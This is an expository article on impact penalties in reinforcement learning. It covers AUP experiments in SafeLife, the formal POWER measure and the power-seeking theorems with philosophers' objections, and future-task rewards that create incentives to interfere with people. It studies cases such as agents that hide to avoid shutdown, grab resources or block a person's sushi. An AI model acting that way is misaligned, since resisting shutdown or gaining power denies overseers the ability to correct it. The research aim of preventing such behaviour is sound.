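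Green patterns lie in between, and the reward ignores them, so a careless agent will walk straight through them. Wainwright and Eckersley rule out the easy fix of subtracting points for damaged green cells during training, because the test is meant to show whether an agent can avoid damage that nobody has listed.

The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end with those in a copy of the level that ran for the same length of time without the agent. It uses the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one arrangement into the other. Shifting a cell slightly adds little to the score, and a missing or extra cell adds 1. An agent that never disturbs a green pattern scores 0, and each disturbed pattern typically adds about 4.

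Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. The agents learned the tasks within two million steps. Their side effects fell by 30 to 50% early on, as they made fewer blunders, but fell no further as they became more skilled. A simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state made things worse in levels with spawners, because agents would destroy a spawner rather than let it change the board. Wainwright and Eckersley named relative reachability and AUP as possible remedies, but thought both needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments.

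### Learning the auxiliary goal

Turner and colleagues could not use the gridworld method unchanged in SafeLife. A reward that gives each of billions of states its own random number has no pattern for a neural network to learn, and an agent will hardly ever see the same state twice. They needed an auxiliary reward that was still arbitrary but had some structure. They trained the agent in three stages.

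For the first 100,000 steps, the agent acts at random and records what it sees. These images train an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which an encoder compresses each image and a decoder tries to reconstruct it. Here the encoder compresses each image into a single number, which becomes the auxiliary reward. The encoder is trained only to produce a number that helps the decoder reconstruct the image, so nobody chooses what the number represents.

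For the next million steps, the agent ignores the task and tries to make this number as large as possible. In doing so, it trains a network to estimate each action's Q-value under the auxiliary reward.

In the last 3.9 million steps, a new policy learns from the AUP reward. The Q-network stays frozen, and its estimates affect the policy only through the reward. At each step, the program compares the network's values for the chosen action and the no-op, and subtracts the difference, weighted by $\lambda$, from the task reward. This requires no simulation of the level, but the penalty can reflect later damage only if the network has learned to predict it. The weight $\lambda$ rises steadily from 0.001 to 0.1 so that the agent learns the task before the penalty becomes strong. If the penalty is too strong too soon, the agent avoids it by standing still.

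AUP trained for five million steps in total, the same number as the ordinary PPO agent, which used all of them to learn the task. Each run took about 8 hours of GPU time with AUP and 6 with PPO.

The penalty does not apply during the first two stages, when the agent acts at random for 100,000 steps and then pursues an arbitrary goal for a million. Such unrestrained behavior is harmless in a game but would not be in a real robot. Another NeurIPS reviewer of Turner and colleagues' paper doubted that such long random exploration would be practical in realistic settings, and added that these settings may also lack an obvious no-op.

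### Results on four tasks

Each agent trained on a set of eight randomly generated levels. Each task had four such sets, and most methods had 18 runs in total. Turner and colleagues scored the agents on their training levels, so the main results do not show how the agents would behave in new levels.

| Task | What the agent has to do | AUP's side effects, compared with PPO | AUP's reward, compared with PPO |
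|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | Build patterns in the blue areas | 27.8% | Higher |
| prune-still-easy | Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| append-still | Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| append-spawn | Build patterns with spawners present | 39% | 111% |

AUP reduced side effects on every task, and on two of the four it also earned more reward than PPO. On append-still-easy, AUP started on the task 1.1 million steps late, caught up with PPO by step 2.5 million, and was ahead by step 2.8 million. Wainwright and Eckersley had expected a trade-off between safety and performance. Turner and colleagues suggest that the trade-off may hold for optimal policies but not for learned ones. They speculate that the penalty may act as a shaping reward, an extra signal that makes the task easier to learn. That would be odd, because designers normally need to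 know the task to construct such a signal.

On append-still, AUP was safer than PPO but earned less reward, and its episodes averaged about 780 steps, compared with 472 for PPO. On append-spawn, AUP's episodes were a third shorter than PPO's.

A simple penalty on changed cells prevented more side effects than AUP on prune-still-easy and append-still, although the agent earned less reward. On append-still-easy, both methods did well on side effects, and AUP earned more reward. Only the agent changes these levels, so counting changed cells nearly measures the hidden score. In levels with spawners, the board kept changing whatever the agent did, and under the simple penalty the agent wandered around and usually earned nothing. AUP's advantage is that it did reasonably well in both kinds of level. AUP also penalizes the agent little for pushing a crate aside if it can push it back, whereas the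 simple penalty counts every displaced cell.

Turner and colleagues also replaced the encoder with a random projection, which multiplies the brightness of each part of a shrunken screen by a random number and adds up the results. On append-still-easy, this version caused as many side effects as DQN, another standard algorithm trained without a penalty, and on prune-still-easy it was no better than PPO. It came close to the encoder version on append-still. The paper contradicts itself about append-spawn. It reports in one sentence that the random projection did extremely poorly, and in another that it matched AUP's reward and removed 48% of PPO's side effects. The closing discussion also treats it as a success. The listed penalty weight is 0.001 for the random projection, while the final weight for the encoder version is 0.1. The two rewards may have had different scales, but the comparison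 still does not isolate the encoder's effect.

The exact percentages may not generalize. Turner and colleagues tuned their settings only on append-still-easy, the task where AUP did best. When they later ran the same default settings on other randomly generated levels of that task, AUP caused just over half of PPO's side effects instead of 27.8%, and earned 98% of PPO's reward. In a blog post on the results, Turner noted how much the outcome varied between sets of levels. He also could not explain why AUP did so much better on append-spawn than on prune-still-easy, which looks like the easier task.

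In the published reviews of Turner and colleagues' paper, reviewers raised similar doubts. One pointed out that several of the learning curves overlapped heavily, and asked what a given percentage of side effects would mean outside the game. The most enthusiastic reviewer still regarded the study as a proof of concept rather than a thorough comparison of methods, and wanted the comparison to include a reachability penalty. This reviewer also suggested using the task reward as the auxiliary reward, which the paper did not try.

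### What happened when the settings changed

The additional runs on append-still-easy varied one or two settings at a time. As expected, raising the final value of the penalty weight $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at still higher values it stopped moving. The useful range was therefore fairly narrow, even though the agent had time to learn the task before the penalty reached full strength.

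Turner and colleagues trained agents on 8, 16 or 32 levels, and also with a fresh level for every episode. AUP's side effects tended to rise with the number of levels, but in every case even its worst setting caused fewer side effects than PPO. The result with fresh levels is the best evidence that AUP was not just memorizing where the green patterns were, since an agent that never plays the same level twice can't do that. However, this evidence comes only from the easiest building task.

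The size of the encoding had a more confusing effect. With one number per image, AUP did well on a few levels but earned less reward as the number of levels grew, perhaps because a single number can't describe so many different boards. With a fresh level every time, using 16 numbers could reduce side effects considerably without lowering the reward. In most other cases, though, larger encodings came with more side effects. Rewards built from larger encodings were also harder to learn, so the Q-networks were probably less accurate. One of the reviewers of Turner and colleagues' paper noted that it is therefore impossible to tell whether a richer auxiliary goal is worse in itself or just badly estimated.

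### Why one arbitrary goal might be enough

Turner and colleagues were most surprised that a single auxiliary reward sufficed, because the small Options grid had needed about five and SafeLife is much larger. They were also surprised that four or eight rewards did worse than one, since in the gridworlds additional rewards had reduced side effects without hurting task performance.

They conjecture that optimal values are strongly correlated across reward functions. Destroying a pattern would then lower the agent's prospects for many goals, usually including whichever one they picked. They add that this correlation might also explain why Schaul and colleagues could train one network to estimate values for many goals.

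A correlation could arise in a small grid if, for example, every state has its own random reward and the agent can reach any state and stay there. For a patient agent, the best state is the one with the highest reward, which is equally likely to be any of them. An action that cuts off half of the states then removes the best state for half of all possible goals. The chance that it leaves the best state available for all five randomly drawn goals is $1/2^5$, or about 3%. This holds even if none of the goals resembles the designer's, as long as they depend on the same states.

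This reasoning is not conclusive for SafeLife, because the encoder's output is not a separate random number for each state. If almost any goal would work, the random projection should have done about as well as the encoder, but on at least two tasks it did not. The choice of goal therefore seems to matter, and nobody established what the encoder's output measured. It may have depended heavily on the number of live cells on the screen, for example, which would make it more closely related to the hidden score than "random" suggests.

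The poor results with four and eight rewards don't show whether a varied set of goals would help. The runs that varied the number of rewards kept the default encoder, which outputs a single number. By the paper's description, all the auxiliary rewards in such a run were therefore that same number, at most multiplied by different positive constants, so they had the same optimal policy. The agent was given several separately trained estimates of one goal, not several goals. Why that made the results worse remains unexplained.

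### Objections and later uses

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, reviewed AUP together with relative reachability and similar penalties. One of their main worries is chaotic environments, where small disturbances grow and even an ordinary step makes the future very different from the one in which the agent did nothing. Every action therefore gets a large penalty. If $\lambda$ is large, the agent does nothing, and if it is small, the penalty no longer distinguishes real damage.

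SafeLife only partly tests this. Its rules are chaotic, but the green patterns in these four tasks mostly stay as they are until something disturbs them. AUP is also less vulnerable to the problem than a penalty on changed states, because AUP penalizes a change only if it affects what the agent could achieve.

Another objection is that the size of an impact does not determine whether it is bad. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and incurs a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. No value of $\lambda$ fixes this. AUP could distinguish the two if its auxiliary rewards reflected what people care about, but the designer would then have to specify those values by hand, which the penalty was meant to avoid. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a high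 penalty could instead prompt the agent to ask the designer for feedback.

They also criticize inaction rollouts, because an agent considering a jump would have to assess it as if it could do nothing to prepare to land.

Few researchers seem to have rerun the SafeLife experiments since 2020. In *Auxiliary Utility Preservation*, the GitHub user udeepam published code that applies the method to Procgen, a set of randomly generated video games. To limit side effects without auxiliary goals, Miret (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, trained a separate safe agent for each environment and penalized the main agent when its action probabilities differed from the safe agent's. The same safe agent can restrain agents with different tasks. Miret reports that this approach matched methods whose penalties were written for the specific task.

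More recent papers have mostly borrowed the idea rather than the algorithm. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* applies the same form of penalty to language-model agents. It replaces Q-values with scores from a group of overseers and adjusts the penalty's weight as the agent works. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026), a research agenda for groups of cooperating agents, proposes protecting a supervisor's ability to intervene instead of any one agent's options.

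Scaling AUP to SafeLife took less engineering than Turner had expected. In the blog post on the work, he was hopeful about practical uses but still somewhat pessimistic about using such a penalty to limit the impact of an AI with general, human-level abilities.

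## How formal power relates to the two penalties

AUP measures the change in value for each auxiliary goal separately. A program with the same estimates could instead track only their average across goals. The formal measure of power in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* is based on this average.

### From average value to POWER

For a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions, goal-averaged value is

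$$\bar{V}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s)\right].$$

It puts a number on a view from philosophy, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Turner and colleagues see two problems with using it as it stands. It includes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect, and it usually grows without limit as the discount factor approaches 1. Their measure, which they write in capitals, corrects both:

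$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right].$$

The subtraction removes the current reward. The factor in front turns a discounted total into an average reward per step, so if every reward lies between 0 and 1, POWER does too.

Suppose each state has its own reward, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end, a state it can never leave, collects the same reward forever. That reward averages 1/2, so the dead end has POWER 1/2. If the agent can instead either stay where it is or move to a neighboring state and stay there, it will settle in whichever state has the higher reward. The larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3, so its starting state has POWER 2/3. From a third state in the paper's example, the agent can visit a neighbor but can't stay there, so it can collect the neighbor's reward only every other step. With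 $\gamma = 0.9$, this third state has POWER of about 0.59.

A free choice among $k$ such states gives POWER $k/(k+1)$. The second option therefore adds 0.167, while the tenth adds less than 0.01.

An action seeks more POWER than another if the states it leads to have, on average, at least as much POWER. This definition is relative, so staying switched on with few options counts as seeking power compared with shutting down, but not compared with taking control of a warehouse. It doesn't depend on intentions or on other people's power.

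Moving around a room hardly counts as seeking power under this definition. If two states are one step apart in both directions and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$. AUP's penalty for such steps is small for the same reason.

### Gains, losses and the difference between them

We can write both penalties and the change in POWER in terms of two numbers. The derivation below is not from any of the papers, but it uses only their definitions.

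For each of the $n$ auxiliary goals, take the Q-value of the action minus the Q-value of the no-op:

$$\Delta_i = Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing).$$

Let the average gain $G$ collect the increases and the average loss $L$ the decreases, each averaged over all $n$ goals:

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(\Delta_i, 0), \qquad L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(-\Delta_i, 0).$$

Each goal contributes to $G$ or to $L$ but never to both, so

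$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta_i = G - L, \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\Delta_i| = G + L.$$

The difference $G - L$ is the change in goal-averaged value. The sum $G + L$ is the AUP penalty before scaling by $\lambda$. A relative-reachability-style penalty counts only $L$.

To bring in POWER, suppose that rewards depend only on the state. A Q-value is then the current reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state. The current reward is the same whatever the agent does, so it cancels. Write $s_a$ for the state after the action and $s_\varnothing$ for the state after the no-op, and average over the possibilities if there is chance involved. Then

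$$G - L = \gamma\left[\bar{V}(s_a) - \bar{V}(s_\varnothing)\right].$$

Rearranging the definition of POWER gives $\bar{V}(s) = \bar{R}(s) + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\text{POWER}(s)$, where $\bar{R}(s)$ is the average reward of state $s$ across the goals. If that average is the same in every state, it cancels too, which leaves

$$G - L = \frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma}\left[\text{POWER}(s_a) - \text{POWER}(s_\varnothing)\right].$$

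With $\gamma = 0.9$, the factor is 8.1. Going from the dead end to the state with a free choice of two raises POWER by 1/6 and goal-averaged value by 1.35.

Under these conditions, an action seeks more POWER than doing nothing if and only if its average gain is at least as large as its average loss. A POWER-seeking agent would maximize $G - L$, which it could compute from the Q-values that AUP already uses.

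### Three actions compared

Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, each worth 0.5 if the agent does nothing. The agent could break something that only the third goal needs, acquire a resource that helps with all three, or swap options so that its prospects improve for the first goal and worsen for the third.

| Action | Values of the three goals | Change in average value ($G - L$) | Loss-only penalty ($L$) | AUP penalty ($G + L$) |
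|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Break something | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | −0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Grab a resource | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | +0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Swap options | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

A power-seeking agent grabs the resource. The loss-only penalty doesn't stop it, because no goal has become harder to achieve, whereas AUP gives grabbing the largest penalty.

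*Conservative Agency* explains that an agent should be penalized for gaining ability as well as for losing it, because its designers need to be able to correct it and need it to remain able to pursue the corrected goal. Suppose the agent predicts that it will be shut down if it does nothing. Hiding somewhere in the factory would keep its auxiliary values far above what they would be after shutdown. Because this counts as a gain, a penalty on losses alone would let the agent hide.

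AUP also has a drawback here, because it penalizes breaking something less than either of the other two actions. With $\lambda = 1$, an extra task reward of 0.2 would be enough to make the agent break something, but not to make it grab the resource or swap options. A designer worried mainly about damage might prefer the loss-only ranking.

A more direct way to try to stop power-seeking is to subtract the change in average value from the task reward. Grabbing would then incur a penalty of 0.40. But breaking something lowers the average, so the agent would receive a bonus of 0.17 for it. Amodei and colleagues saw the same problem in penalizing empowerment. Penalizing the absolute change in the average would remove the bonus, but swapping options would still carry no penalty, even though it ruins the agent's prospects for the third goal. Krakovna and colleagues made the same objection to penalizing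 lost empowerment.

### Where the match is exact and where it is loose

Since $|G - L|$ cannot exceed $G + L$, a small AUP penalty guarantees a small change in POWER, as long as both use the same goals and the average reward is equal across states. With $\gamma = 0.97$, an unweighted penalty of 1 allows POWER to change by at most about 0.032 compared with doing nothing. But the agent may accept a large penalty in return for a large enough task reward, so AUP isn't a dependable safeguard against power-seeking. Turner says the dissertation offers no method that reliably prevents agents from seeking power.

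The guarantee does not work in reverse, because AUP penalizes changes in the value of each goal, not just in the average. Suppose a very patient agent would end up in a dead end if it did nothing, but could take an action that leads to a state where it can choose freely between two others. Measured in reward per step, $G$ is 1/4 and $L$ is 1/12, so POWER rises by 1/6 and the AUP penalty is 1/3. If the action leads to a different dead end instead, $G$ and $L$ are both 1/6, so POWER doesn't change but the AUP penalty is still 1/3. We therefore can't tell from the size of the penalty whether the agent has gained power.

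How well relative reachability matches POWER depends on a few details. The penalty compares the values of states instead of Q-values. If outcomes are certain and the baseline is stepwise inaction, this changes the result only by a factor of $\gamma$. If outcomes are random, the result depends on whether the program averages over them before or after it discards the gains. In reachability, the agent also gets a reward only once, on arrival, while in POWER it gets one at every step. This difference only multiplies every value by $1/(1-\gamma)$ if the agent can stay in any state it reaches; otherwise, the two measures can rank states differently.

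The match is even looser in SafeLife, where the default version of AUP used one auxiliary reward. With a single goal, at least one of $G$ and $L$ is always zero, and the penalty measures how much the agent's prospects for that goal change. This change can stand in for a change in power only if the values of other goals rise and fall with that goal's value, as Turner and colleagues conjecture they do. The encoder's output also need not be equal in all states, so part of a change in the goal's value may come from immediate reward rather than from POWER.

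POWER depends on which goals the distribution contains, even when there are many. If the only possible goal is to be in the dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER of any state. A designer who picks the auxiliary rewards therefore also decides what counts as power.

All of these comparisons use optimal values, which can be misleading for an agent with limited knowledge. Turner and colleagues give the example of a lottery. Some policy picks the winning ticket, but it would be odd to say that a person has the power to win. So they define a second version of POWER that uses the best policy the agent knows for each goal. By this definition, an agent can gain power by learning, even if its environment doesn't change. Suppose there are five possible end states, with uniformly distributed rewards. The agent's POWER is 1/2 while it acts at random, 3/4 once it knows how to reach three of the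 end states, and 5/6 once it knows how to reach all five.

The ideal and practical versions of POWER can also differ on which action seeks power. If both unfamiliar end states lie to the right, going right may seek more POWER in the ideal sense while going left seeks more in the practical sense. A trained Q-network's estimates may match neither version, because they can also be wrong about what the agent's own policies would achieve.

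### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The theorems give conditions under which an agent with an ordinary goal tends to want POWER, which nothing so far implies. To avoid choosing a distribution of goals, Turner and colleagues consider all permutations of a reward function, which rearrange the same rewards among the states. In their definition, one action tends to be optimal over another if, for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations favor the first action as favor the second.

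Suppose a patient agent can settle in any of ten end states, one of which is shutdown. For any ten different rewards, only one in ten ways of assigning them to these states gives shutdown the highest reward, so avoiding shutdown is optimal in the other nine in ten.

The theorems generalize this kind of counting. Suppose that, once we relabel the states, everything the agent could do after going left has a counterpart after going right, and that going right also offers additional options. If a reward function favors left, swapping the rewards of matching states gives one that favors right. So left can never be the better choice for most reward functions. Going right also leads to states with more POWER for most distributions over reward functions. These results hold for any discount factor, but they require a strict symmetry and limits on how the agent can move between states. For example,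 the agent must not be able to come back after going left, or to reach either region by some other action.

A second set of results covers agents that maximize only their long-run average reward. For these agents, the symmetry has to hold only for the places where they could end up, not for the routes there. Such agents tend to avoid any single terminal state, and designers often represent shutdown as one. In the paper's Pac-Man example, the rules stay the same but the rewards are arbitrary. Most reward functions then make it optimal to avoid dying immediately, because the player can reach thousands of other outcomes by staying alive.

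The same reasoning suggests that most reward functions favor leaving a vase intact, at least at first, because breaking it removes options. An agent breaks the vase on its way across the room because its reward doesn't depend on the vase, and such a reward is not typical of the permutations. So the theorems predict some caution as well as some power-seeking.

None of this is true by definition. In one small environment, going north leaves the agent three places to settle, and going northeast leaves only two of them but avoids a detour. When rewards are drawn from a uniform distribution, going north gives the agent more POWER, 3/4 against 2/3. But going north is optimal only when the best place is the one that going northeast rules out, which happens a third of the time. POWER is an average over goals, so a large advantage for a few goals can outweigh a small disadvantage for many.

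The original theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent observes completely. In a later chapter of the dissertation, Turner extends the argument to many non-optimal procedures that designers can redirect by changing their parameters. He shows that the more power is at stake, the larger the share of parameter settings that lead to power-seeking. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Krakovna and Kramar made a related argument in 2023 that an agent that has learned one of the goals compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

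These extensions still depend on assumptions about how training selects goals. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that the original results do not show that arbitrary learned policies or deployed systems must seek power. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at everyone else's expense, and they acknowledge that they don't yet understand formally when seeking POWER would disempower others.

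### The dispute over what the theorems show

Philosophers have mostly accepted the mathematics and argued about what it implies about real agents. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that agents are likely to pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. Money would help most people with most of their goals, but few would rob a bank, even if they could get away with it. An argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, which Thorstad thinks the theorems don't support. An agent whose goal is to benefit humanity or save the whales can also seek to be in the best position to achieve it.

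Thorstad also objects to the counting of states. Suppose the designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions make it optimal to go there, which would make the danger easy to fix. One could reply that a sensible agent would treat all the Dreamland states as much the same, but then counting states was never a good guide to what agents want.

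Dreamland is also a problem for measuring POWER. If the agent can settle in any of 99 Dreamland states and each has its own random reward, entering Dreamland gives it POWER of 0.99. Under the random rewards that Turner and colleagues used on their small grids, this would count as a large gain in ability. Krakovna's advice to describe states coarsely applies here too.

Another objection is that an agent acts on the goals it has, not on permutations of them. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and the fact that the opposite preference exists doesn't mean he could easily have had it. Training that is even moderately good at teaching values could make most permutations irrelevant. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this objection, noting that some permutations may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.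 But they add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

This seems to be the strongest of Thorstad's objections, because the theorems contain no model of training. But it concerns predictions about agents whose goals have nothing to do with power. If a designer rewards an agent for raising goal-averaged value, the agent has a reason to seek POWER regardless of what permutations of other goals would favor.

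In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are random. In a one-off choice between two actions with different expected consequences, random desires are equally likely to favor either. Unlike in Turner and colleagues' setting, the agent can care about how an outcome comes about. For example, an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi might prefer not to pause its calculations to disempower humanity, even if disempowering humanity would leave it with more computers.

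Gallow does find that random desires are biased toward actions that leave less to chance, actions that preserve the agent's desires, and actions that give it more choices later. The last bias resembles the result about keeping options open. However, Gallow argues that having more choices later is not the same as surviving or acquiring resources, although they can coincide. He concludes that the biases give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe. Something can also be useful to have but not worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many goals, but becoming one would take too much time.

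Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that anyone who claims that power promotes most goals needs an account of what promoting a goal means. POWER contains one possible account, in which promoting a goal means raising its optimal value, but this applies only to goals that a reward function can express.

Tarsney (2025) is the most sympathetic of these philosophers to the claim. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* responds to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's argument, and defends a limited version of the claim without assuming that the agent maximizes a discounted sum of rewards. The agent chooses between positions, each of which lets it bring about certain probability distributions over final outcomes. If one position allows everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it than the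 other. If that position expands the set of achievable distributions in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and would even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get there.

Few real choices are so clear. In most, the agent gains some options and gives up others, as in the three-goal example. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what an agent with random goals will tend to choose, unless we know more about how its goals arise. The theorems are more informative when an agent has a real chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. They are less informative in a world like today's, where seeking power is risky and can mean giving up other things the agent might want.

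Tarsney also points out that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If friends are ordering pizza and each would go along with whatever anyone suggested, each has absolute power over the toppings. Power becomes at least partly competitive when they want different things and won't give way.

The proof that no complete ranking exists uses an example that is directly relevant to the choice of auxiliary goals. The example has ten possible outcomes and compares two positions. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. An agent that would be happy with any outcome but one prefers the first position, where it is certain to be satisfied, to the second, where its chance is 11/12. An agent that wants exactly one outcome prefers the second position, where its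 chance is 1/4 instead of 1/9.

The auxiliary goals in relative reachability are all of the second kind, because each one is to reach a particular state. If these ten outcomes were the states, moving from the second position to the first would lower every goal's value by about 0.14, and moving the other way would incur no penalty. If the designer instead chose ten goals, each to avoid one outcome, moving from the first position to the second would lower every goal's value by about 0.08, and the opposite move would incur no penalty.

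## When preserving options becomes a reason to guard or gain them

Breaking a vase lowers an agent's reward whether its designer penalizes lost options or rewards the agent for having them. The two approaches lead to different behavior when someone else is about to remove an option, or when the agent could gain one that its task does not need. Researchers have tested both situations in small grids, and in several tests, changing the sign or baseline determined whether the agent left a person's food alone or let its designers switch it off.

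### Rewarding readiness for future tasks

In their 2020 paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues began by asking why side effects matter. Krakovna explained on AXRP that a broken vase would make no difference if nobody ever used the room again after the agent crossed it. It matters because someone may later want the vase for flowers at a dinner party. The method therefore treats the current task as the first of two. The agent does not know what the second task will be, but that task will start in whatever state the first one leaves behind.

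At each step, the agent receives an auxiliary reward on top of the task reward:

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i^*(s).$$

Here $V_i^*(s)$ is the reachability of state $i$ from $s$, $F(i)$ is the probability that the future task is to reach $i$, and $\beta$ is a weight. The factor $D(s)$ is 1 if the current task ends in $s$ and $1-\gamma$ otherwise, because the method treats discounting as a chance of $1-\gamma$ that the task ends at each step. Krakovna and colleagues made every state equally likely to be the goal, so the sum is the average reachability of all states. This is a goal-averaged value, and the agent earns more reward by raising it.

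Krakovna and colleagues expect tasks that involve reaching a single state to cover many other tasks, because an agent that has left each of two vases intact can also do a task that needs both. An older method, which rewards an agent for being able to return to its starting state, is the special case in which only one future task is possible.

This reward also encourages interference, such as taking sushi away from a person who is about to eat it. The 2020 paper gave the first formal definition of this incentive. An agent with no task should do nothing, so the definition removes the task reward and leaves only the auxiliary reward to maximize. The agent has an incentive to interfere if some policy then earns more than a baseline policy such as doing nothing.

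The paper's smallest example has only two states, which we can think of as "sushi on the table" (state 0) and "sushi eaten" (state 1). By default, the world moves from state 0 to state 1 after one step and stays there. The agent can block this for as long as it likes. In state 0, both states are still available: state 0 has a value of 1, because the agent is already there, and state 1 has a value of $\gamma$, because it is one step away. In state 1, the values are 0 and 1. Blocking therefore earns more whenever

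$$F(0) + \gamma F(1) > F(1), \qquad \text{or} \qquad F(0) > (1-\gamma)\,F(1).$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$ and equally likely tasks, the average value is 0.975 if the agent blocks the event and 0.5 if it doesn't. The agent has a reason to block unless the task that the event serves is at least 20 times as likely as the task that the event rules out, or at least 100 times as likely with $\gamma = 0.99$. Blocking only delays one goal by a step, while letting the event happen rules out the other goal for good. Delay reduces the value less for a more patient agent, so it has a stronger reason to interfere.

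### Credit only for what was possible anyway

To remove this incentive, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent with an imaginary reference agent that has followed the baseline policy since the start of the episode. Both then attempt the future task from wherever they are. If one arrives first, it waits, and the agent collects the reward only when both have arrived. The slower of the two therefore determines the value:

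$$V_i^*(s, s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\, N_i(s'))}\right],$$

where $s'$ is the reference agent's state and $N_i$ is the number of steps to goal $i$. If nothing is left to chance, this is just the smaller of the two values, $\min(V_i^*(s), V_i^*(s'))$.

In the two-state example, the reference agent is in state 1 after the first step and can never get back to state 0. If the agent blocks the event, it gets $\min(1, 0) = 0$ for the first task and $\min(0.95, 1) = 0.95$ for the second, an average of 0.475. If it lets the event happen, it gets 0 and 1, an average of 0.5, so blocking no longer earns more. In every deterministic environment, no policy can earn more auxiliary reward than the baseline policy, because the agent can't collect a reward before the reference agent reaches the goal state.

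The minimum also makes the method equivalent to relative reachability in such environments. The loss that relative reachability penalizes for goal $i$ is

$$\max\big(V_i^*(s') - V_i^*(s),\, 0\big) = V_i^*(s') - \min\big(V_i^*(s),\, V_i^*(s')\big).$$

The first term on the right depends only on what would have happened by default, so the agent can't influence it. Rewarding the minimum is therefore the same as penalizing the loss. Suppose a goal has a baseline value of 0.8. An agent that lowers the value to 0.5 loses 0.3 under either rule, and an agent that raises it to 0.9 gets no credit for the extra 0.1. In the previous section's terms, the minimum counts the average loss but not the average gain.

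The baseline policy represents what happens by default, which may not be safe or good. If a shelf is about to collapse on the vase, an agent that lets it collapse has caused no side effect, and the auxiliary reward gives the agent no reason to step in.

The guarantee can fail when events are random. Suppose a person has a 10% chance of walking in and knocking over the vase, and the program simulates the reference agent separately. If the agent does nothing, its vase is intact in 90% of runs and so is the reference agent's, but both are intact in only 81%. By keeping the person out, the agent raises this to 90%, so it again has a reason to interfere. The incentive disappears if the same random events happen to both agents, because their vases then survive in the same 90% of runs. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving both simulations the same random seed. Outside a simulator there is no seed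 to share, and Krakovna said on AXRP that this was not a satisfying answer.

### Exact and learned versions

The experiments used the Sushi and Box grids from the earlier work, a simpler Vase grid in which the vase stands on the shortest path, and two puzzles in which boxes block the way to coins. In the puzzles, the agent can collect the coins faster by pushing boxes into places where they get stuck. Some agents calculated reachability exactly, while others learned it with two small neural networks, one for the current state and one for the goal. For each step the agent took, the program updated the estimates for ten goals drawn from 100 stored states the agent had visited.

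The table shows the average number of interference events (for Sushi) or side effects (for the other grids) per episode over the last 1,000 training episodes.

| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to the starting state | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
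| Future tasks, exact, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Future tasks, learned, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, learned, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The ordinary agent never touched the sushi. The agent with exact values and a reward for keeping options open took it in every episode, and adding the baseline, a comparison with the reference agent, stopped this completely. When the values were learned and therefore imperfect, the baseline still reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 per episode.

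The learned agent without a baseline interfered less than the exact one, but this doesn't show that it was safer, because it also protected boxes and vases less reliably. Inaccurate estimates probably weakened its incentive to preserve options, both wanted and unwanted. The learned agents' lower discount factor (0.95 instead of 0.99) may also have contributed.

Adding the baseline made no difference to side effects on the other grids, where only the agent changes anything and there are no outside events to interfere with. But the two rewards differ numerically, and the learned results still match to the last digit, including the margins of error, so both sets of results may come from the same runs.

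Krakovna and colleagues used the largest weight $\beta$ that still let each exact agent earn its full task reward and each learned agent earn at least 90% of it. This choice made an incentive to interfere most likely to appear. A designer who chose a smaller weight might have missed the incentive on this grid and encountered it later. Only one grid tested for interference, and it contained one dish and one person.

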